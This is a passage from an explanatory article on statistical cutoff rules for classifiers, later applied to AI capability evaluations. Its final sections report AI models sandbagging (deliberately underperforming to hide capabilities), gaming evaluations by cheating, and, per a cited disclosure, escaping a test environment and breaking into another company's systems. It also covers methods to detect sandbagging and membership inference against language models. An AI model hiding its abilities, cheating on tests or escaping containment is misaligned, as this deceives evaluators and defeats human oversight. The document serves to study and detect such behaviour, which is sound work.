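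Neither test accounts for an evaluator who tries several scores and picks the best one. If someone tries 20 unrelated, uninformative scores on 10 examples from each population, the chance that at least one has a cutoff that looks 80% accurate is about 66%. Combining scores creates even more chances to find a high accuracy by luck. *Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* (2025) develops similar tests for straight lines that separate two groups on a pair of measurements, partly to check whether high accuracy came only from trying many pairs.

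The simplest remedy is to choose the cutoff on some of the examples and measure its error on the others. In Franz and von Luxburg's lie-detection data, the best cutoffs did slightly better than chance on the trials used to choose them but no better than chance on held-out trials. Held-out error is unbiased but imprecise. If the true error is 15%, an estimate from 100 held-out examples has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Holding out examples also leaves fewer for choosing the cutoff. This does fairly little harm to a threshold, whose excess error grows slowly as the sample shrinks, but it can severely harm density estimates that already had too little data.

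### How many negatives does a false positive limit need?

Optimism matters more when the evaluator promises to keep the false positive rate below a limit. If the limit is 5%, the obvious method is to set the cutoff so that at most 5% of the negatives in the sample score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 examples from two normal populations whose means were two standard deviations apart. The true false positive rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better. More data would make the violations smaller but no less frequent, because the true rates would still be centred on the limit.

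Their solution is to leave a safety margin based on ranks. The evaluator sorts n negatives by score and puts the cutoff at the k-th lowest. The true false positive rate exceeds a limit α only if this cutoff is below the score that exactly a share α of all negatives exceed. For that to happen, at least k of the n negatives must score below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the limit is at most

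the sum over j from k to n of C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n negatives. The evaluator picks the smallest k for which this chance is acceptably low, say 5%. No assumption about the distribution is necessary.

The strictest choice puts the cutoff at the highest negative score. This cutoff exceeds the limit only if all n negatives fall below the critical point, which has probability (1 − α)^n. For 95% confidence, n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α), which is 59 negatives for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The same numbers apply to a cutoff fixed in advance, provided that no fresh negatives score above it.

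The minimum number of scored examples is enough for the guarantee, but not for a good detector. The next table shows the results when the evaluator flags the higher group in the running example, with a 5% limit and 95% confidence.

| Negatives available | How many may score above the cutoff | Positives caught in a typical sample |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 64% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 73% |
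| Distribution known exactly | – | 75% |

With 59 negatives, the cutoff's actual false positive rate is usually only about 1%, so the evaluator misses positives that a looser cutoff could catch while staying within the limit.

The method works for any score, including an estimated likelihood ratio, but the evaluator has to estimate that ratio from one set of negatives and set the cutoff with another. A raw score needs no estimation, so every negative can help set the cutoff. With 80 negatives and a 5% limit, an evaluator could use all 80 to set a single threshold on the raw score. With the optimal rule, at most 21 would be left to estimate the negatives' density, because the rest would be needed to set the cutoff.

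Sometimes there are fewer than 59 examples of the type whose misclassification must be limited. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of that type and 150 of the other. They assume normal distributions with equal spread, which lets them calculate a cutoff from any number of examples. The calculation extends the fitted curve into a tail where there may be no data. If the real tail is heavier than the normal one, the false positive rate can exceed the limit, and the sample may not show it.

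By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who wants to limit missed positives needs 59 positives, which is a problem when the positives are models known to be dangerous. The examples must also be independent draws from the population. Fifty-nine transcripts from one honest model could support a claim about that model's transcripts, but they count as only one example for a claim about honest models in general.

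## How can one tell that one threshold is failing, and what replaces it?

Without assumptions about the populations, an evaluator can't measure how much a threshold loses, but serious failures often show up in simple plots of the scored examples. The earlier example of a 100-question test shows a pattern to look for, where most positives tend to score above the negatives but a tenth of the positives, which may be underperforming on purpose, score well below them.

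### Four signs to check, in order

The first step is to draw a histogram of each population on the same scale. With 100 models from each, about eight positives and about one negative score 28 or lower. Means and standard deviations alone would hide this cluster of low-scoring positives.

The next check is the ROC curve, which in this example climbs steeply to a true positive rate of about 90%, stays almost flat, and reaches 100% only at the far right. A cutoff of 32 flags about 96% of the negatives but only 91% of the positives, so the curve is below the diagonal at that point.

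A small dip in a sample's ROC curve below its concave hull is weak evidence that one threshold is failing. If no two scores are equal, the curve is a staircase, and it is concave only if every positive outscores every negative. Gneiting and Vogel note that curves from real samples are typically not concave. The evaluator therefore has to check whether a dip is larger than chance would produce.

*Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) proves that the hull is the best-fitting curve if the likelihood ratio is monotone. To build the hull, the evaluator sorts the examples by score and merges neighbouring blocks whenever the higher-scoring block has a smaller share of positives. The ten models used earlier to illustrate counting have first-group scores of 33, 38, 41, 44 and 49 and second-group scores of 42, 47, 52, 58 and 66. With the second group as the positives,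 merging gives a share of 0 up to 41, one half from 42 to 49, and 1 from 52 upwards.

The evaluator can then keep the scores, draw new labels at random using these shares, and record the largest dip in each artificial sample. If few of the artificial dips are as large as the real one, a monotone likelihood ratio is a poor explanation for the real dip. The test is rough when there are few examples.

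The third sign is a likelihood ratio that changes direction as the score rises. To check for this, the evaluator can divide the scores into perhaps five or ten bands with equal numbers of examples and calculate the share of positives in each. In the example, the share is high in the lowest scores, falls, and rises again. Narrow bands give noisy estimates, since a share of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 examples. Wide bands can mix a small cluster with its neighbours.

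More than one peak in a score density is the weakest sign that one threshold is failing. If both populations mix weak and strong models in different proportions, both densities can have two peaks and one threshold can still be the best rule. One threshold also fails badly for two normal curves with the same mean and different spreads, though each has only one peak. An extra peak matters if it puts part of one population on the opposite side of the other population from the rest.

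### A second crossing where there are no data

Many evaluators fit a normal curve to each group instead of looking at the raw scores. The two fitted standard deviations almost always differ, so the curves cross twice, and the second crossing may be an artefact of the fit.

*A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (Ghosal and Chen, 2024) uses the level of a blood marker, CA199, in 90 patients with pancreatic cancer and 51 people without it. The logarithm of the level averages 5.4 in the patients (standard deviation 2.3) and 2.5 in the others (standard deviation 0.9). Normal curves with these means and standard deviations cross at 3.8 and again at 0.2, so they imply that an extremely low level is also a sign of cancer. But the same curves put only about one of the 90 patients below 0.2, which is too few to justify diagnosing cancer from a low level.

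Whether such a fit visibly distorts the ROC curve depends on q, the difference between the means divided by the difference between the standard deviations. According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, the fitted curve crosses the diagonal at a false positive rate of Φ(q), and the distortion is noticeable when q is between −2 and 2. In the running example, q is 15/5, or 3, so the curve crosses at 99.9% and the distortion isn't noticeable. For the cancer marker, q is just under 2.

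"Proper" ROC models, which guarantee a concave curve, are the standard solution to this problem. The bigamma model assumes two gamma distributions with the same shape and different scales, so the log likelihood ratio is linear in the score and one threshold is optimal. The proper binormal model keeps the two normal distributions but ranks cases by their likelihood ratio instead of their score. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) points out that this ranking produces a proper curve under very general conditions.

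The proper binormal curve describes a rule with two cutoffs on the score, though it is easy to misread as describing a single threshold. In one of Ghosal and Chen's simulations, the populations have standard deviations of 1 and about 3.6. Ranking the cases by likelihood ratio gives an AUC of 0.84, while ranking them by score gives only about 0.68. An evaluator who publishes the 0.84 and then uses one cutoff on the score is reporting the performance of a different rule.

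A proper model can also overestimate accuracy when it assumes the wrong distributions. In another simulation, both populations follow exponential distributions, with means of 1 and 3.5. One threshold is optimal, and the true AUC is 0.77, but the proper binormal model estimates 0.86 on average. Normal curves with the same means and standard deviations cross at −1.05 and 2.6, and they put about 10% of the positives below the lower crossing. Those positives would be easy to identify, but they don't exist, because exponential scores can't be negative.

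Ghosal and Chen propose a more flexible model. They replace each positive's score with the share of negatives that score higher, and require that the density of this share never rise. This makes the ROC curve concave without assuming a particular shape for the positives' scores. In the exponential simulation, the model's average estimate was within 0.001 of the true value. Like the bigamma model, however, it assumes that high scores are the evidence for being a positive. If the low-scoring cluster is real, such a model smooths it away, so one has to check the histogram before fitting it.

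### Flagging both ends of the scale

If positives do score at both extremes, the obvious replacement is to flag everything below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. If they cluster in the middle, the evaluator flags scores between the cutoffs instead. Martínez-Camblor, Corral and colleagues extended the ROC curve to such rules in *ROC curve generalization for non-monotone relationships*. For each false positive rate t, they consider every way of dividing t between the two ends and keep the division that catches the most positives. The resulting curve is never below the ordinary one, because one option is to give all of t to one end.

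*movieROC* (Pérez-Fernández, Martínez-Camblor and Corral-Blanco, 2025) applies this to liver cancer, using 62 tumours and 62 samples of neighbouring healthy tissue. The expression of gene 20202438 tends to be more extreme in tumours, either higher or lower. One cutoff gives an AUC of 0.547, barely better than guessing, while two cutoffs give an area of 0.765 under the generalized ROC curve.

| Rule for gene 20202438 | Tumours caught (of 62) | False alarms (of 62) | Accuracy |
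|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.806 | 19 | 6 | 60.5% |
| Above 0.799 | 25 | 9 | 62.9% |
| Below 0.718 or above 0.830 | 25 | 6 | 65.3% |

The improvement in the table is much less striking than the rise in AUC. Compared with the better of the two single cutoffs, the two-sided rule catches the same number of tumours with three fewer false alarms. Even that gain is probably optimistic, because the cutoffs were fitted and tested on the same tissues, and the researchers picked this gene to illustrate the method.

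Martínez-Camblor and colleagues warn that the generalized curve overstates the accuracy of weak markers. They also used white blood cell counts to identify critically ill children at high risk of death. The AUC rose from 0.520 to 0.740 when they flagged counts below 10,200 or above 24,900. This rule caught 9 of the 12 high-risk children and wrongly flagged about 64 of the other 176. There is a good medical reason to expect trouble at both ends of the scale, but 12 high-risk children split between the two ends are too few to set either cutoff precisely.

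A two-sided rule is also harder to explain. With a single threshold, a limit on false positives determines the cutoff. With two cutoffs, infinitely many pairs give the same false positive rate, so whoever chooses the pair can change which cases are flagged without changing that rate. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues add that someone flagged under a strict limit may be cleared under a looser one, which is hard to defend to that person. Their method can require that anyone flagged under a strict limit stays flagged under a looser one, and for the liver gene this only reduces the area under the ROC curve from 0.765 to 0.762.

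The two cutoffs also need to be chosen together. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range* discusses pregnancy, where both low and high haemoglobin can lead to low birth weight, and criticises the common practice of drawing a separate ROC curve for each end of the range. If each cutoff wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, together they wrongly flag 10%.

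### A grey zone with referral

An evaluator can also use two cutoffs to mark out a grey zone, like the undecided middle range in Gessaman's rules, and refer the cases in it for a closer look. This helps even when the likelihood ratio is monotone, because it addresses overlap between the two populations' scores.

C. K. Chow's reject rule determines where the grey zone should be. Suppose the harm of referring a case is a fraction r of the harm of misclassifying it. The evaluator should refer a case when the chance of misclassifying it is greater than r. If r is more than one half, no case is worth referring, because the better guess is wrong at most half the time.

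Suppose that in the running example the two groups are equally common and a referral does a fifth as much harm as a mistake. The evaluator then refers models whose likelihood ratio is between ¼ and 4, which are those scoring from 42.3 to 50.4. (The exact rule also refers models scoring between 19.6 and 27.7, but less than 1% of either group scores there.) Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator makes about 60 mistakes and 262 referrals, compared with 146 mistakes under a single cutoff. The total harm falls from the equivalent of 146 mistakes to 113.

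Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease use two cutoffs with a grey zone between them. *Cut‐points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers set these cutoffs for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that indicates the disease. They scan each participant's brain for deposits of amyloid, another protein, and label the participant positive or negative. Then they fit a model that predicts this label from the blood level, often together with age or a genetic risk factor. They set the lower cutoff where the test catches, for example, 95% of the amyloid-positive participants, and the upper one where it correctly identifies 95% of the amyloid-negative ones. Patients in between may need a scan or a lumbar puncture.

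The share of participants in the grey zone depends on how strict the two limits are. Hazan and colleagues report that Brum and colleagues found 13.5% to 41.0% of participants in the grey zone, using limits from 90% to 97.5%. With both limits at 95%, Ashton and colleagues found 13.0% to 22.9%, depending on the group of participants.

These cutoffs fix error rates within each population, so they don't adjust to the base rate as Chow's rule would. In memory clinics, about 80% of the patients whom doctors suspect of having Alzheimer's may have amyloid deposits. Suppose the lower cutoff misses 5% of those with deposits and clears 80% of those without. Out of 1,000 such patients, the test would clear 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, so one negative result in five would be false.

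Scanners, staff and laboratories for confirmatory testing are scarce in many places, and a wider grey zone means longer waits. The confirmatory tests aren't perfect either. Studies set the cutoff for the brain scan anywhere from 13.5 to 24 on the standard amyloid scale. Hazan and colleagues mention the option of offering anti-amyloid drugs only to patients above the upper cutoff and treating an intermediate result like a negative one. The treatment decision would then use a single, strict threshold.

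An evaluator can use a grey zone to make a test look better by referring the hard cases and quoting accuracy only for the rest. In the running example, the error rate among the classified models is about 8%, but only because more than a quarter of all models are referred. Any accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the share of cases referred.

### A probability in place of a verdict

In the running example, a cutoff at 47 puts models that score 48 and 60 in the same group. If the two groups are equally common, the model that scores 48 has a 58% chance of belonging to the second group, and the model that scores 60 has a 99.9% chance. Reporting these probabilities instead of only the group preserves that difference.

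Gneiting and Vogel suggest using the merged shares that form the hull as probabilities. For the ten models above, this gives probabilities of 0, one half and 1, and the zeros and ones are clearly overconfident. This method also forces the probability to rise with the score. If low scores may be suspicious too, the evaluator can use a logistic regression that includes the square of the score. This form is exactly right for two normal populations, because their log-likelihood ratio is quadratic in the score. But the regression again relies on the fitted curve wherever examples are scarce.

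Heart failure research shows why one might distrust a published cutoff. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 33 studies that tested whether patients below some level of peak oxygen uptake were more likely to die. Eighteen found a significant threshold, at values from 10 to 18 ml per kg per minute. These thresholds correlated strongly (0.86) with the average uptake of each study's patients. The studies that found no significant threshold had mostly tested cutoffs much further from their patients' average.

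Giannoni and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15%, with no step. The usual analysis found a "most significant" threshold every time. When they repeated it on subgroups with different average risks, the threshold moved with the average.

This is a strong argument against treating a cutoff as a biological fact, but a weaker one against using a cutoff to make decisions. A single cutoff is still the best rule when risk changes smoothly in one direction. It should be chosen by weighing the harms and benefits of treatment, not by searching for the smallest p-value.

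Probabilities need more data than a cutoff because they have to be accurate across the whole scale. If an evaluator has 100 cases with a stated probability of 30%, the observed share of positives has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The probabilities also depend on the base rate. If only one model in ten belongs to the second group, the 58% for a score of 48 becomes about 14%. Someone who wants a model to look safe can therefore argue for a low base rate without changing the score.

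The choice of cutoff also leaves plenty of room for manipulation. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, list ten criteria for choosing one. On data from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, four of the criteria agreed for two blood markers but not for a third. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, compares four criteria under five ways of estimating the ROC curve, which allows up to 20 "optimal" cutoffs for the same score. The evaluator should fix the criterion and the estimation method before seeing the results, especially when there are two cutoffs to choose.

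### A second measurement

Sometimes the score itself is the limitation, and a new measurement helps more than any new rule. For the liver tissues, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues also applied a single cutoff to a weighted sum of three genes. This caught 46 of the 62 tumours with 9 false alarms, while the best-balanced single cutoff on gene 20202438 caught 25 with as many false alarms. One of the added genes separated the tissues well by itself, so it probably accounts for much of the gain. These figures also come from the data used to choose the weights.

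Membership inference, or guessing whether a particular text was in a language model's training data, is a clearer example of the same problem. The usual score is the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Training on a text tends to lower its loss, so the simplest rule flags every text whose loss is below one cutoff. But a proverb may have a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy, and a list of random digits may have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

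Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss by 0.1, that typical loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the loss on the same text varies between models trained in the same way with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both sources of variation are normally distributed, the two populations are only 0.2 standard deviations apart on the raw loss, and the best global cutoff is right 54% of the time. If the evaluator knows what loss to expect on each text from a model that wasn't trained on it, subtracting that loss removes the variation between texts. The gap becomes two standard deviations, and the accuracy rises to 84%.

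| What the evaluator compares | Accuracy | Training texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The loss with one global cutoff | 54% | 1.7% |
| The loss with that of one reference model | 76% | 18% |
| The loss with its exact expected value for each text | 84% | 37% |

None of the four signs would reveal the weakness of the global cutoff, because no other rule based on the loss alone does better.

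Carlini and colleagues developed this idea in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and fitted a normal curve to the text's rescaled losses from each group of models. They used the likelihood ratio between the two curves as the text's score, and applied a single cutoff to that score instead of to the raw loss.

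For a large language model, training each reference model of the same kind is expensive. The middle row of the table assumes a single reference model trained in the same way but without the text, and few outsiders could produce one. A smaller or differently trained reference model would be cheaper, but some of the difference in loss would then come from its size or training.

The choice of comparison texts can distort the result as well. If the texts known to be in the training data are all older than the texts known to be outside it, a rule may seem to detect training when it only detects age. Whoever supplies the reference models and the comparison texts can therefore change the result without changing the cutoff.

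## Can a cutoff score tell which AI models have a dangerous capability?

A developer checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold for biological weapons by giving it related tasks and inferring the answer from its scores, because it can't let someone try to make a weapon. The evaluator again has to assign the model to one of two populations, but this time one of them may have no known members.

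### From scores to decisions

The simplest method is to compare a new model with an older one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, a developer may accept a new model if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model the developer already considers safe enough to release. The older model's score is the cutoff. The developer does not need to know the score distributions and only has to assume that a model with lower scores is never more dangerous. Grayson makes a similar assumption, that the chance of being a positive never falls as ability rises.

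The comparison can't rule out a dangerous capability in a model that is more capable than all its predecessors. For such models, developers test particular skills that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory work. They often use human experts' results to set the cutoff. If novices who use the model still perform well below expert level, the developer takes this as evidence that the model doesn't supply the missing skill. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this assumes novices well below expert level can't do unacceptable harm.

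METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template policy for developers behind the frontier. A model needs no further testing under the template if it scores below all of several cutoffs and had no special training on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the cutoffs blank, but they should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%.

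Judging a model safe only if it scores low on every test makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of exceeding each of five cutoffs, independently, it exceeds at least one of them 41% of the time. A dangerous model with a 30% chance of staying below each cutoff stays below all five only 0.2% of the time. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so both effects are smaller in practice.

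A developer has to test a model more thoroughly once it exceeds a cutoff, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous. For leading models, the Frontier Model Forum describes a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, including experts' attempts to misuse the model and trials that compare novices with and without access to it. The cutoff mostly determines which models get these expensive tests. Once a model has exceeded a cutoff, METR's template requires the developer to repeat the tests at least every six months.

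Under the template, developers of more advanced models should publish two scores for each capability threshold. The first is a score below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't reached the threshold. The second is the developer's best estimate of the score a model would get if it had reached the threshold. Scores between the two form a grey zone like the one in the blood tests for Alzheimer's disease.

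### One number for several skills

Some evaluators condense many results into a single capability level. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, describes one way to do this in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The method groups tasks by difficulty and finds the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a fixed value, such as 10%. With a 10% cutoff, two models that both succeed 10% of the time at level 5 get the same capability level, even if one succeeds 90% of the time at level 4 and the other only 15%. Irregular admits that the method loses information but defends it because decisions often need one number.

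The loss is more serious when an attack requires several skills. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes a score of at least 40 out of 100 in phishing and at least 40 in moving between machines once inside. A model with scores of 90 and 10 has the same total as a model with 50 and 50, but only the second can carry out the attack. No rule based on the total can separate them, however many cutoffs it has. Irregular therefore recommends listing the combinations of skills that would make an attack possible, with a minimum level for each skill, and treating a model as a risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination.

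These minimums are hard to justify. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how a team at Anthropic tried to combine levels of hacking, planning and social engineering and found that it couldn't defend the result. The team instead tested sabotage in short interactions. It used the results to simulate hundreds of thousands of them, about a year's use, and worked backwards to a threshold.

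This approach can lead to very strict thresholds. If a model succeeds at serious sabotage once in 100,000 interactions, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300,000. A test of 1,000 interactions would contain no successes 99% of the time.

### Nobody has a sample of dangerous models

An evaluator can test plenty of harmless models, but there may be no model known to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. In that case, the evaluator can estimate how many harmless models a cutoff flags, but not how many dangerous ones it misses.

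In the running example, a cutoff of 50 flags about 2% of the first group, whatever the second group looks like. It misses half of the second group if that group's mean is 50, 31% if the mean is 55, and 7% if the mean is 65. Without examples from the second group, there is no way to tell from the data which mean is right.

Human experts are the usual substitute, but a model can match an expert on a written test without being able to give the help that the expert could give in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute that leading models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. In one study, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading model as for people with only the internet.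 But in a laboratory trial with 153 people, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure.

The trial suggests, though not strongly, that an expert-level cutoff on a written test would flag models that don't yet make novices dangerous. If 10% of people succeed without AI and the trial has two equal groups, it would more likely than not miss a doubling to 20% with AI. The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more.

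CSIS argues that how dangerous a model is depends on who uses it. A trained biologist with a laboratory and materials may need only a little advice, while a novice lacks almost everything. The same model can therefore be harmless when one person uses it and dangerous when another does, so evaluators need a separate cutoff for each kind of user.

The harmless models aren't an ideal sample either, because many of them are related. A developer may release several sizes of one model, and other people may adapt copies of it. Suppose an evaluator has 60 harmless models, ten from each of six families, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8. Their average score is about as precise as the average for seven independent models. These 60 models therefore don't meet the earlier requirement of 59 independent negatives for a 5% limit on false positives.

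### Why the cutoff should be low

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a missed capability usually does more harm than unnecessary testing, so developers may prefer to test too many models. The formula for two bell curves of equal width shows how far this preference can move a cutoff. Suppose harmless models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, and one model in ten is dangerous.

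| Harm of a miss, if a false alarm counts as 1 | Best cutoff | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.5 | 17% | 15% |
| 100 | 38.0 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.4 | 91% | 0.04% |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is below the average score of harmless models. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, using the test reduces the total harm by only about 4% compared with flagging every model.

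The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. A few more weeks of testing may be acceptable in exchange for a tenfold reduction in misses. Halting development is far more disruptive, so it would be a mistake to use the same cutoff for both decisions.

A low cutoff also allows for improvements after the test. Users often find better prompts and tools once a model is available, so the model may be able to do something a few months after release that it couldn't do at first. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for these improvements or setting an expiry date for the results.

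### When the score stops separating models

Developers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a standard formula that helps explain why this is a problem. The chance that a model with ability θ passes a question of difficulty b is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is a²P(1 − P). This is highest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When the chance is 97%, it takes about nine questions to learn as much.

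Suppose that harmless and dangerous models are equally common, all the harmless ones have the same ability, all the dangerous ones have an ability 0.6 higher, and a is 1. On 100 questions of medium difficulty, the two groups average about 43 and 57 correct answers, the separation ratio D is 1.5, and the best cutoff is wrong about 7% of the time. On 100 much easier questions, they average 96 and 98, D is about 0.5, and the best cutoff is wrong 31% of the time. A single cutoff is the best rule based on the total score for both tests, so no other way of using that score would reduce the easy test's error rate.

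A cutoff below expert level has a similar problem once all leading models pass it. It flags them all, so it no longer helps the developer decide which to worry about. Developers respond by writing harder tests, but then they need a new cutoff, which they again have to choose without examples of dangerous models.

Scores can also depend heavily on how the evaluator counts successes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

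If a safety policy had a cutoff of 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it by one method of counting and above it by the other two. Testing the model on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because the methods differ in what counts as a success.

Cheating can be evidence of the capability an evaluator wants to measure. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their test environment, broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. An evaluator who counted these attempts as failures and looked only at the score might place the models below a cutoff for dangerous hacking ability, even though they had carried out a real attack.

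### A low score can mean inability or concealment

Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to do this to avoid restrictions, or a model might do it without being trained to. Refusals also lower scores but are easier to notice, so some developers test versions of their models with weaker safety restrictions. If dangerous models can sandbag, a lower score doesn't always mean a model is less likely to be dangerous.

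Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Harmless models can't solve any of them, so they guess and average 25 correct answers. Dangerous models have a 60% chance of being able to solve each question, and they guess when they can't. If they don't deliberately underperform, they average 70 correct answers, which is the 60 they can solve plus a quarter of the other 40.

Suppose a fifth of the dangerous models conceal their knowledge by choosing a wrong option whenever they know the right one. These models score only on lucky guesses, so they average 10.

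| Correct answers | Likelihood ratio, dangerous to harmless |
|---|---|
| 10 | 280 |
| 15 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 230 |

The likelihood ratio is high at both ends of the score range and very low around 25. If the two groups are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the best rule flags scores of 15 or lower and 48 or higher, and is wrong about 1% of the time. The best single cutoff flags only scores of 48 or higher, so it misses all the concealing models and is wrong 10% of the time.

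A second cutoff helps only because these models hide their capability in a way that shows in their scores. If they answered at random instead, they would average 25, like the harmless models. The single cutoff would still be wrong 10% of the time, but no other rule based on the score would do better.

Psychologists already use below-chance scores to catch people who fake an impairment. Someone who truly can't remember a picture should pick it out of a pair about half the time, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognizes the picture and avoids it. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that such scores are strong evidence of faking but are rare, even among people who fake.

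Cacioli tried the method on three small language models, which were told to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions in four subjects, with 500 questions per subject. Random guessing would give 10%. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none was significantly below chance.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F more than half the time, whatever the question. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than when it was trying to do well.

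The models that ignored the instruction to "underperform" were able to avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0%. They didn't treat "underperform" as an instruction to avoid correct answers. More capable models might, so the result is weak evidence about how leading models would behave.

A sudden preference for certain answer positions is another possible sign of sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) argues that this preference could persist even if a model's accuracy looks plausible, but concedes that a sophisticated model might also imitate an honest model's choice of positions.

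### Which questions does the model get wrong?

The pattern of right and wrong answers can be more informative than the total score. Suppose a is 1 in the formula above, and two questions have difficulties of −2 and 2. A model that gets exactly one of them right is about 55 times as likely to get the easy one right as the hard one, whatever its ability. If a model keeps failing easy questions while passing hard ones, something is probably wrong.

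Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this idea to a safety benchmark. They told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, so these models exaggerated their safety instead of hiding a skill. The researchers calculated how well each pattern of responses fitted the model's estimated ability and flagged any fit that would be among the worst 10% in a comparison group of 171 models.

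This single cutoff caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour only in one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. But a model that has become more cautious on every question can look like one that has always been cautious. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs an earlier estimate of the model's ability.

A false positive rate of 10% is high if few models sandbag. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively and the test catches 80% of those, only about one in 13 flagged models is selectively sandbagging. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to another test.

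### Adding noise to the model

Another approach is to interfere with the model and see whether its score rises. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise should rarely make an honest model much better, but in a model that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), it may disrupt that behavior before it destroys the underlying skill.

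The researchers tested five models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, once with a normal prompt and once with an instruction to do badly. They raised the noise level in 100 small steps and repeated this with five random patterns of noise. Then they divided the highest accuracy by the accuracy without noise.

This improvement ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.07 for the honest versions, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for the sandbagging versions. A single cutoff from about 1.08 to 1.17 would separate these averages, although individual results vary more than averages do.

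A cutoff just above 1 would be too low. The ratio uses the highest of hundreds of noisy accuracies, so luck inflates it, just as luck makes the best cutoff in a sample look better than it is. When models answered honestly, the average ratio was above 1 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Trying more noise patterns would raise the ratio further and so require a higher cutoff.

The ratio doesn't need another cutoff at the low end. It can't be below 1, since the highest accuracy is chosen from results that include the one without noise. If noise fails to disrupt a model's sandbagging, its ratio looks like an honest model's.

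Tice and colleagues classified the models with decision trees, which can apply several cutoffs to the ratio. In a later version of the study, with more models and a mathematics benchmark, they compared the trees with a linear classifier, which in effect uses one cutoff.

| Patterns of noise per result | Accuracy of the decision trees | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.1% | 86.7% |
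| 3 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 86.9% |

With five patterns, the trees do much better than the linear classifier. This may not be a reason to use several cutoffs, because it is hard to see why a larger improvement would ever be evidence of honesty. The linear classifier may have put its one cutoff in the wrong place, perhaps because a few enormous ratios influenced the fit. Choosing the cutoff by counting mistakes, as Stoller did, would test the single threshold more fairly. With one pattern, the measurements are noisier and the trees do slightly worse than the linear classifier, probably because they fit noise in the data.

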